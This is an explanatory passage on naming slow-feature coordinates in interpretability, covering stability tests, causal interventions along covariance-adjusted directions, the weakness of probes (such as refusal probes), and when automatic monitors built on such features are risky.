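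### What it takes to name a coordinate

Calling a feature "topic" implies that it will follow the topic in other texts and ignore everything else. The feature should at least be stable, which one can test by training SFA on two separate recordings, applying both sets of functions to a third, and correlating the outputs. For features with close Δ-values, one should compare the subspaces they span. The recordings should also differ in their conditions, since a change in how an agent moves is enough to change its slow features. Noise can also degrade a feature. In one of Konen and Koch's tests, adding 5% noise to the series cut the first feature's correlation with the slow wave from 0.999 to 0.60, though a wider window raised it to 0.80.

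A stable feature may still be a nuisance, so the user also has to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. With the toy, this means changing the lighting while the toy stays still, then moving the toy under constant light. With text, one could place the same passage early and late in a document, or rewrite it in another style. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why observation alone may not be enough. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

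A probe is weak evidence that a model uses a feature. Suppose a probe accurately predicts from a language model's activations at some layer whether the model will refuse a request. The information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it there, because an earlier layer may represent another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. A plausible label is weak evidence too. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic scores for labels can be high even for random structure.

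Changing the coordinate and observing what happens gives stronger evidence. A linear slow feature with weight vector *w* can be changed on its own by adding a multiple of *Bw* to the input, where *B* is the input's covariance matrix. This leaves every other slow feature unchanged because the features are decorrelated. Adding a multiple of *w* itself usually changes other features too. In the two-source example, the weights were (1, −1) for the first feature and (−1, 2) for the second, so adding (1, −1) to the sensors raises the first feature by 2 and lowers the second by 3. For the first feature, *Bw* is (2, 1), and adding it raises that feature by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. These are also the weights with which the first source enters the two sensors. A nonlinear feature has no single direction of this kind.

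The intervention is informative only if something downstream uses the coordinate, such as the later layers of a language model or an agent that acts on the features. Joshi and colleagues note that even if editing a layer changes a model's refusals, this doesn't show that the layer contains *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the edit will work on new kinds of request. An edit that moves many features at once, as in the Persistent SAE experiment, also doesn't show what each feature contributes.

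Some researchers reply that this standard is too strict for much useful work. Joshi and colleagues describe a movement towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges a method by measurable results rather than by whether it explains the model. They acknowledge that interpreted concepts have helped chess grandmasters improve, but argue that causal analysis helps predict when such successes will carry over to new conditions.

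How much evidence we need about a coordinate therefore depends on how we use it. A slow feature that correlates with topic can help someone search a large archive or find where a conversation changes subject, whatever role it plays in the model. The person can read the passages it finds and discard a wrong one in a few seconds. An automatic monitor that relies on the same feature is riskier, because the correlation may fail on unfamiliar text without anyone noticing.
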